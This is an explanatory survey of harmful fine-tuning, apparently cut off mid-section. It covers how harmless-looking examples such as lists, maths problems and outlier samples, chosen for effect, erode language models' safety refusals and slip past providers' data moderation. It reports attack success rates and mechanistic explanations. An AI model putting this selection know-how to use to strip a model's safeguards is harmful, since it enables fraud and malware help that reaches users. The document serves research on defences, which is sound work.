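# Why safeguards against harmful fine-tuning fail when the training data are chosen from harmless examples, and what stronger safeguards would need to do

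## Fine-tuning services and the safety training they can undo

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at one task or to give its answers a particular form. A law firm, for example, might want a model that summarises contracts in its house style. Few customers can train a large model themselves, so OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell the training as a *fine-tuning service*. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy.

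The copy starts with the original model's safety training, which makes it refuse to help with things like fraud or malware. Fine-tuning can erode that refusal even when the training examples are harmless, and some harmless examples do far more damage than others. A customer who wanted a less careful model could therefore choose the most damaging ones and upload a file with nothing objectionable in it. Researchers have proposed safeguards for every step of a fine-tuning job, with mixed success against data chosen this way.

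### How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning does to it

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Some of that text is harmful, and pretraining gives the model no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with good answers, which for harmful prompts are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces the whole problem of harmful fine-tuning to this order, because the model has already absorbed the harmful material and safety training only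 suppresses it without removing it.

The *aligned model* is the model its developer releases, after this training and before any customer fine-tunes it. "Aligned" here means only that the model refuses harmful requests.

A customer's job then applies the supervised method once more. Suppose the file holds $m$ examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $a_i$. Starting from the aligned model, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this average, the loss, as small as it can:

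$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the customer's answer when it sees the prompt. An answer with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6 to the sum; once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it contributes about 0.7. Since a model writes one token at a time, the log probability of a whole answer is itself a sum over its tokens,

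$$\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, a_{i,<t}),$$

so every token of every answer pulls on the weights. The prompt's own tokens do not appear as targets. The model learns to give the answer, given the prompt.

The training loss measures the model only on the prompts in the customer's file. If none of them is a harmful request, the model can stop refusing such requests without the loss rising, so nobody watching the training curve will notice.

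### What the customer and the provider each control

The customer chooses the training data and does not need much of it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples. In the standard setup that Huang and colleagues describe, the customer controls only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm and all its settings, and may filter or alter the uploaded file.

Real services give customers more control than that. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of passes through the data, a multiplier on the learning rate (which governs how far each step moves the weights), and the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the service trains alongside the original ones. The records of an OpenAI job list similar settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language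 Models Compromises Safety*, found that settings more aggressive than the developer recommends generally do more to weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests.

The provider keeps the weights, and the customer can only send requests to the new model. This makes safeguards possible, because the provider can check the data before training starts and the finished model before anyone can use it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own hardware faces no such checks.

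A provider could in principle repeat the original safety training after every fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues say providers usually do not because the safety dataset is large, so the cost would recur with each request, and because repeating the training might damage the skill the customer paid for. A safeguard therefore needs to keep the model safe while letting it do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the safeguard.

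Huang and colleagues suppose that most customers who damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests do so by accident, because they cannot or do not inspect their data. A few may do it deliberately. The survey raises the possibility of a customer doing so to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers.

### Two ways to measure lost refusal

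For both common measures, the tester sends the fine-tuned model a list of harmful requests. The *attack success rate* is the share of these requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If it answers 16 out of 200, the rate is 8%. Researchers use the term even when the damage was accidental. A second model usually judges the responses. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the percentage of responses that GPT-4o classifies as harmful.

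The *harmfulness score* is the average of the grades a judge model gives to each answer, from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). A low average can still include a fair number of very harmful answers. For example, grades of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2.0, the same as four grades of 2, but only the first model gave anyone real help.

Qi and colleagues report the harmfulness score and the share of answers rated 5, which they call the harmfulness rate. This rate is stricter than an attack success rate because it excludes answers rated 3 or 4.

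### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues ran their experiments soon after Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. Safety work then focused mostly on what users could get out of a fixed model by clever prompting. Qi and colleagues studied what happens when users can change the model. They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

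Two of their training sets recur throughout the later research. Alpaca is a collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions that Stanford researchers assembled, with answers from an OpenAI model. Dolly holds about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Neither set is about safety. Qi and colleagues trained the model on each for a single pass and compared the damage with that from data meant to undo its safety training.

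| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness score before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.82 | 1.06 → 4.54 |
| 10 handwritten examples that train obedience (worst result) | 1.00 → 4.67 | 1.02 → 4.27 |
| Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 1.05 → 1.79 |
| Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 1.05 → 1.61 |

(The starting scores differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, which the testers kept in place for the test.)

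Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary tasks, weakened safety less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average grade was 2.47, but the share of its answers graded fully harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning drew harmful answers more often than other requests did, in both models and with every harmless dataset in the comparison.

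Harmless data do not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues aligned a Llama 2 model themselves, then fine-tuned it on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and found that its harmfulness hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate partly because it kept harmfulness down, and labelling sentences is very different from answering the open-ended requests in Alpaca. Accidental damage is a real risk, but its size depends on the data and the training.

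### Harmful data, harmless data, and harmless data chosen for their effect

The research covers three situations that call for different safeguards but are easy to confuse because people call them all "harmful fine-tuning".

A customer using openly harmful data uploads prohibited requests with answers that comply. This severely damages the model's safety training, as the table shows, but the harmful text is visible in the uploaded file. The natural remedy is *moderation*, which means using a classifier or a judge model to check the text for harmful content.

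In accidental weakening, a customer who only wants a better model fine-tunes it on *benign examples*, which contain nothing harmful in either the prompt or the answer. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils, relies on the original model's safety training, and never tests whether the chatbot is still safe. The school is acting in good faith and would gladly accept a fix from the provider that left the chatbot's teaching intact.

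In the remaining situation, the *data-selection attack*, someone picks out the benign examples in an ordinary dataset that weaken refusal most (*safety-degrading examples*) and uploads only those. Qi and colleagues foresaw this attack but did not carry it out, and they pointed out that it "fundamentally challenges the training data moderation defenses". Later researchers selected such examples and found that they did much more damage than random samples of the same data.

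The ten handwritten obedience examples in the table fall between these. They contained no toxic language, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. But a reader would probably guess their purpose, since they gave the model a new identity whose first duty was to obey. A reader would find no such hint in the examples from a data-selection attack, because each one came from a public dataset that thousands of people have used for ordinary purposes.

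### What providers state about models and checks

The proprietary models that customers can fine-tune tend to be a provider's smaller or older ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026, ten days after the general release of Google's frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had earlier opened Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite to tuning in preview, and it also offers tuning of open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, lets customers fine-tune several of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on its Bedrock service. On SageMaker, another AWS service, customers can also train Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models, according to AWS's *New serverless model customization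 capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025).

OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service figures in much of the research, is shutting that service down. It closed fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and to inactive customers in July, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. The guide's worked examples use GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions.

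OpenAI gives the most detail about its safety checks. After training, it tests the new model in thirteen categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and if the model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI's current guide does not give the thresholds or the test prompts. Customers can also use checkpoints, which are working copies of the model from the last three passes through the data, but the guide does not specify whether each checkpoint goes through the same tests. OpenAI said in 2023 that it moderated uploaded training data, but the safety section of the current guide covers only the finished model.

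Microsoft's early 2025 documentation for its Azure service describes checks before and after training. Microsoft first scans the training data, and if it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails at no charge, with a message that names the categories. After training, Microsoft evaluates the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. A data-selection attack should pass the scan because its data contain no harmful content, so only the evaluation could catch it.

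Google Cloud mentions no safety check on uploaded data or tuned models in its overview of tuning for Gemini. The evaluation it offers with a tuning job is optional and measures quality; the sample code grades the model's fluency. Google may well run checks that it does not describe. Any provider has some reason to keep its checks secret, since an attacker who knows the threshold knows how much damage will pass. But when providers keep them secret, outsiders cannot know whether those checks have ever been tested on harmless examples chosen to weaken a model's safety training.

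### Where in a job a safeguard can act

In a fine-tuning job, the developer first produces the aligned model. The customer then uploads a file, and the provider trains the model on it and releases the result for use. The defender has different options at each step.

Before any fine-tuning job begins, the developer can try to make the aligned model harder to damage, or clean the pretraining text. This protects every later job, but the developer has to act without knowing what data those jobs will use.

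When the training file arrives, the provider can moderate it, or estimate how each example would affect the model and remove those with the worst effects. It can also add *safety examples*, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. Egler and colleagues stress that any filter that checks examples one at a time is limited, because in the attacks that are hardest to detect, every example is harmless. During training, the provider can add a penalty or constraint that keeps the new model close to the aligned one, a technique called *regularisation*.

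After training, the provider can try to repair the weights, and it can test the model and withhold it if it fails. The last safeguard is to filter requests and answers while the model is in use. Google does this for Gemini, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* notes that the filters block harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". If a model had lost its refusals, such a filter would not restore them, and any harmful output it missed would reach the user.

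## Which harmless examples weaken refusal, and by how much

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) carried out the data-selection attack that Qi and colleagues had foreseen. They found that fine-tuning a model on 100 carefully chosen harmless examples could undo its refusals about as thoroughly as fine-tuning it on 100 openly harmful ones. Later studies also found that the choice of examples matters, but their estimates of how much vary widely, especially for newer models.

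### The damage from 100 examples

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the harmful requests that He and colleagues tested. They used keyword searches to remove openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples by how closely they resembled known harmful ones. One ranking used the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), and the other used *gradients* (the changes to the model's weights that training on each example would push toward).

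They trained separate copies of the model on the top 100 examples from each ranking and on 100 random examples, then sent each copy 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the attack success rates below count only answers graded 5, the same cutoff Qi and colleagues used for their harmfulness rate.

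| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Top 100 by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Top 100 by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Bottom 100 by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| The whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate was 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples did at least as much damage. A cruder measure, the share of responses without a stock refusal phrase, showed a similar pattern: 94.6% for the Alpaca examples chosen by representation, 95.3% for the openly harmful ones and 18.7% for random examples.

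The Dolly results are less clear. The five runs behind the 53.3% had a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The bottom 100 examples, which should have been the safest, weakened refusal more on average than random ones, though both figures also varied between runs. Training on all of Dolly, with no selection, weakened refusal nearly as much as training on the worst 100 examples, but selection lets an attacker do that damage with a much smaller file.

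Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found similar damage with the same model and datasets. They chose harmless examples that were unusual for the model, and did not need harmful examples for comparison. They measured the harmfulness score on the 330 instructions from Qi and colleagues, averaging three runs:

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
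|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Chosen by Guan and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Chosen by the gradient ranking of He and colleagues | 3.52 | 3.40 |

Openly harmful examples gave 3.55. The last row matters most for judging the 2024 result, because a separate group reproduced that result with a different test and a different judge model.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models were still useful. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.85 after training on the selected Alpaca examples and 3.61 after training on random ones. Training on so few examples reduced the model's ability whether they were selected or random, so a provider could not have recognised the attack by a drop in quality.

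### What the damaging examples look like

He and colleagues found many lists and a lot of arithmetic among their top-ranked examples. The top Alpaca examples by representation all had answers written as lists or bullet points, such as tips for staying motivated or saving money. The top examples by gradient were more varied, with 45 of the top 100 prompts asking for a list. When the researchers compared gradients with a different group of harmful examples, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began as a list.

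He and colleagues tested whether these formats were damaging in themselves by drawing 100 lists and 100 mathematical examples at random from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on the lists produced an attack success rate of 39.4%, and on the mathematical examples 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a random sample of the whole dataset. Format therefore accounts for part of the effect. The examples chosen by ranking did even more damage, so they must have had something else in common that a reader would not notice.

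Customers with no bad intentions can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it to improve its mathematics, which is an ordinary reason to fine-tune. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, while its attack success rate rose from zero to 41.0%. The choice of problems affected safety far more than accuracy. Training on the 100 problems at the top of the gradient ranking gave 21.0% accuracy and 53.4% attack success, while training on the bottom 100 gave 19.2% accuracy and 19.4% attack success.

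The ranking by representation had found the most damaging examples in Alpaca, but on GSM8K the order was reversed. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked problems gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 bottom-ranked problems.

Answer length is an even less reliable sign. More than nine in ten of the first set of unusual examples that Guan and colleagues examined had very short answers, often just a name or a film title. Training on very short answers weakened refusal, but the model then answered harmful requests just as briefly, which limited the help it gave. Other unusual examples, with longer answers, did more damage, and the model then wrote in more detail.

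In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in Dolly. They ranked examples by how far each would push the model towards compliance, and the 1,000 riskiest had much longer answers than the 1,000 least risky. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were over-represented among the riskiest. Most of the least risky examples asked the model to classify something or to find an answer in a supplied passage. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that training on film-review labels hardly changed a model's harmfulness.

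A filter built on any one of these features would therefore miss many damaging examples and remove a large share of the lists, sums and open questions that customers have good reason to include.

Some of the riskiest examples in *DataShield* are not entirely innocent. One explains how to trick a parent into believing that the writer is too ill for school. Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking the data by how likely each example was to be unsafe according to Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the top 1,000 Dolly examples by that measure gave an attack success rate of 82.5%, compared with 37.0% for random examples and 91.0% for the researchers' own ranking. On Llama 3.1, the Llama Guard ranking gave a much lower rate than theirs (40.8% against 84.8%). So part of the damage from Dolly may come from mildly objectionable entries rather than strictly harmless ones. The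 keyword searches in the earlier studies could also have missed such entries.

### Results on newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a provider today would want to know whether the effect holds for newer models. He and colleagues trained other models on the Alpaca examples they had chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2-13B-Chat had an attack success rate of 71.8% after training on the examples chosen by representation, compared with 28.8% after random examples. The rates were 57.0% and 25.9% for Llama-3-8B, and 49.3% and 34.2% for Google's Gemma-7B. The selected examples did more damage than random ones on all three models, but the gap shrank from 58 points on the original model to 15 on Gemma. Guan and colleagues saw a wider gap on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which had a harmfulness score of 3.22 after their selected examples and 1.63 after random ones.

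Zhang and colleagues trained three newer models on 1,000 examples at a time. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of requests that fine-tuned models are especially prone to answer, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random | Ranking of He and colleagues | Ranking in *DataShield* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 51.3% | 63.8% |
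| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 37.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 72.5% | 83.5% |

Selected Dolly examples severely damaged all three models. Selected Alpaca examples did less damage, and on Llama 3.1 the ranking of He and colleagues barely beat a random draw. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested the same model and dataset in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. They found that this ranking did worse than random, with 11.0% against 22.5%, while their own ranking gave 49.5%. Alpaca therefore contained damaging examples that the older ranking missed.

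The most reassuring result comes from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 100 selected Alpaca examples with ordinary Alpaca data on three small recent models. On AdvBench, the harmfulness scores after the selected examples and after the ordinary data were 1.59 and 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 and 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 1.04 and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B. The largest effect across the paper's three test sets was for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, where the score was 2.24 after the selected examples and 1.69 after the ordinary data.

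Averages this low limit how many answers can be very harmful. Each answer graded 5 is four points above the minimum grade of 1, so an average of 1.59 allows at most $(1.59 - 1)/4$, or about 15%, of answers to have that grade. He and colleagues found 57.0% on the closely related Llama-3-8B with the same test set.

Audio models show a similar spread. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) raised the attack success rate of Kimi-Audio from 4.62% to 87.12% by fine-tuning it on selected harmless recordings. The same amount of random audio gave a rate of 5.38%. On Audio Flamingo 3, the same amount of selected audio gave at most 21.35%, compared with 13.85% for random audio.

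### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that developers have become better at safety training. The shrinking gap from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and Gemma would fit this, but He and colleagues chose those examples for Llama 2, and they might have suited the other models less well. *Safety Offset Learning* leaves the same uncertainty, because its appendix credits the 100 examples to He and colleagues but doesn't specify whether Wang and colleagues chose a new set for each model.

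Older models can also come through this training almost unharmed, which counts against model generation as the whole explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested both older rankings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which the original studies had found severe damage. It compared training on 1,000 examples from the top of each ranking with training on 1,000 from the bottom. On Alpaca, the gradient ranking of He and colleagues gave attack success rates of 5.3% for the top and 6.0% for the bottom, and the ranking of Guan and colleagues gave 3.6% and 4.7%. On Dolly, the gradient ranking separated top from bottom somewhat better, with rates of 22.4% and 11.8%.

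In the same study, harmless examples also seriously weakened refusal in recent models. The researchers used Qwen3-8B to rank the Dolly examples, and training that model on the top 1,000 raised its score to 71.3%, compared with 2.6% for the bottom 1,000. They reused the ranking for Qwen3-32B, which scored 28.9% after training on the highest-ranked examples and 2.0% after training on the lowest-ranked ones. The low scores for Qwen3-4B in *Safety Offset Learning* therefore do not show that the Qwen3 family in general resists being weakened by harmless data.

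Training also differed. He and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, as Guan and colleagues did in their main experiments, whereas both 2026 re-tests trained only an adapter. Adapters alone cannot offer much protection, because Zhang and colleagues also used them and still recorded rates above 80%. The learning rate probably matters more. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, and they suggested a cautious learning rate as a simple safeguard. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* offers some support. Its top-ranked examples took Qwen3-8B to at least 40.9% in the main adapter experiments, but to only 10.7% when the researchers trained all the weights at a lower learning rate. Because they changed both the learning rate and which weights were trained, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

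The choice of judge and test set can also change the measured attack success rate. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Guard have different thresholds for what counts as harmful, and DirectHarm4 was designed to be a harder test than AdvBench. But large differences remain even when the judge and test set match. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples, averaged results over three draws, and used DirectHarm4 and Llama Guard. Li and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 54.0%, while Zhang and colleagues recorded 21.5%. That gap of more than 30 points, whatever its cause, is larger than many of the differences between rankings.

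Re-tests of older rankings may also understate how well those rankings work, because almost all of them appear in papers that propose a new ranking or dataset, and researchers have little incentive to get the best out of a competitor's method. Guan and colleagues had as little incentive, yet found that the examples chosen by He and colleagues worked about as well as their own, which makes the severe result on Llama 2 hard to dismiss. For newer models, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that some selections of harmless data do great damage under some training settings, and that a selection that worked on one model may do little to another.

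All of these studies used open-weight models, the largest being Llama-2-70B-Chat. A provider cannot determine from their figures how much refusal a proprietary model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose under the settings its customers can choose.

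## Why training on harmless examples weakens refusal

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several explanations for why training on harmless examples, such as lists of savings tips, can make a model more willing to help with fraud. The explanations overlap considerably, and each fits some experiments badly. Knowing the cause could let providers predict the damage to models that outsiders have never tested.

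### One training step

Every training example updates the same weights, so a step that lowers the loss on one example also changes the loss on others, including answers that aren't in the customer's file. He et al. used a standard approximation to estimate this side effect.

Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. One step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives new weights

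$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

If the step is small, the loss on another example $z'$ becomes approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla \ell(z';\theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta).$$

Putting the first line into the second gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z';\theta).$$

So a step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. If $z'$ pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer, a lower loss means the model is now more likely to give that answer.

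Suppose a model has only two weights and a learning rate of 0.1, and the harmful answer has gradient $(1, 0)$. A benign example with gradient $(0.3, 0.9)$ has a dot product of 0.3 with it, so one training step on that example lowers the harmful answer's loss by 0.03. A step on another benign example, with gradient $(-0.2, 0.9)$, raises that loss by 0.02. Both examples could be recipes, and a reader could not tell from the text which one lowers the loss, because the gradient also depends on the model's weights.

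He and colleagues compared gradients in a real model, with billions of weights, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1 and ranges from −1 to 1. The similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random examples. Lists and mathematics problems weakened refusal more than random examples did, as their positive similarities would suggest, but they did about equal damage even though their similarities differed. Random examples, with a negative similarity, should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, yet training on 100 of them from Alpaca raised the attack success rate from zero to 13%.

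When He and colleagues ranked harmless examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers, the ranking failed to predict which examples would do the most damage. On Alpaca, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-ranked (attack success rates of 53.1% and 46.6%, respectively). On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did far more damage than the highest-ranked (47.9% against 4.9%). The ranking worked properly only once the researchers also compared each example with refusals.

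They did not establish why, but the two-weight model illustrates a possible reason. Whether a model refuses depends on how likely the refusal is compared with the harmful answer. Suppose the refusal's loss has gradient $(0, -0.5)$. A step on the second benign example raises that loss by 0.045, but raises the harmful answer's loss by only 0.02. Both answers become less likely, but the refusal becomes less likely relative to the harmful answer.

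### What happens over many steps

The formula describes one small step from the aligned model, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change as the weights move. A benign example might start with gradient $(0, 0.9)$, which has no effect on the harmful answer, and have gradient $(0.2, 0.7)$ some steps later. From then on, each step on it lowers the harmful answer's loss by 0.02. He and colleagues acknowledged that their method captures only part of what happens in training, and found that the damage also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each step.

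Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, worked out what this bending could do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the customer's training loss at the aligned weights $\theta^*$, and let $H$ be the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time $t$,

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is the straight-line movement that the one-step formula describes, and the second is the bend away from that line. Springer and colleagues assume that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions among the weights, that $g$ starts out almost perpendicular to them, and that $Hg$ points partly along them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as $t^2$. The loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Near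 the start of training, doubling the time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

The researchers call the resulting damage inevitable, but that is true only if the bend points towards the sensitive directions. They could not measure this on a real model because it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they tested a simpler measure, the overlap between the total weight change and the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the safe ones. It did not identify the 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient as damaging, even though training on them gave Llama-3.2-3B a harmfulness score of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples.

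Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, challenged the gradient explanation more directly by training on the examples that should be safest according to that explanation. They used Llama-3.1-8B as released and two versions they had given extra safety training. Each row below shows attack success rates on the 330 instructions from the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

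| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | Lowest-ranked, method of He and colleagues | Lowest-ranked, method of Guan and colleagues | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Avoiding the examples most similar to harmful data usually reduced the damage, but more than half of the harmful requests still got answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between gradients affects how bad the damage is, and that training on harmless data can break refusal even without that conflict.

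However, their training was unusually destructive. In the main experiment, 100 random Alpaca examples lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training that does this much damage may hide differences between examples that would matter in a less destructive run. Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument better because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

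### The first few words of an answer

A model writes each word based on the words it has already written, so an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training relies heavily on this tendency. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

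The researchers then tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this rate fell to 2.1% when they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, the aligned model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they began its answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

A model can seem safe even if the only thing preventing harmful answers is that it rarely starts them. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.45, even though the model has learned nothing about the harmful subject.

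Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers and found that their predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report the same concentration in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. Ordinary safety training gives the model little incentive to change its predictions beyond those tokens. People who write example answers do not write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

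The concentration can be avoided. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of this training spread across the assessment.

Harmless data can disturb a model's opening words because aligned models also learn stock openings for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" A customer's examples usually begin with the answer itself. The model assigns that opening a low probability, so the first few tokens produce large gradients. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these large early updates also disturb the openings of refusals.

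The timing of the damage supports them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. Ten training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% on SAMSum and 13.6% on SQL Create Context. More than 600 steps later, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. Damage this early does not look like the slow bending that Springer and colleagues describe, although a count of harmful answers could miss gradual changes inside the model.

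On this account, training on lists should weaken refusal because lists start immediately with an item. He and colleagues also suggested that training on lists might change the start of a response from an apology to "1. The first step is". Very short answers should weaken refusal too, since the opening makes up most or all of the text. This fits Guan and colleagues' finding that models trained on such answers gave curt replies to harmful requests, as if training had changed little except how the model begins a response.

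In the Dolly results in *DataShield*, long answers did more damage than short classifications. A one-word label is as direct as an answer can be, so directness at the start of an answer cannot be the only thing that matters.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. They defined two directions in activation space, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

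For the harm-perception direction, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. At each layer $l$, they subtracted the average for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones:

$$v_l^{\text{perception}} = \bar h_l(\text{harmless prompts}) - \bar h_l(\text{harmful prompts}).$$

For the compliance direction, they paired the same prompts with two kinds of answer, one that complied and one that refused. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and took the difference:

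$$v_l^{\text{compliance}} = \bar h_l(\text{complying answers}) - \bar h_l(\text{refusing answers}).$$

Projecting a new activation onto one of these directions gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so activations can shift along one with little change along the other.

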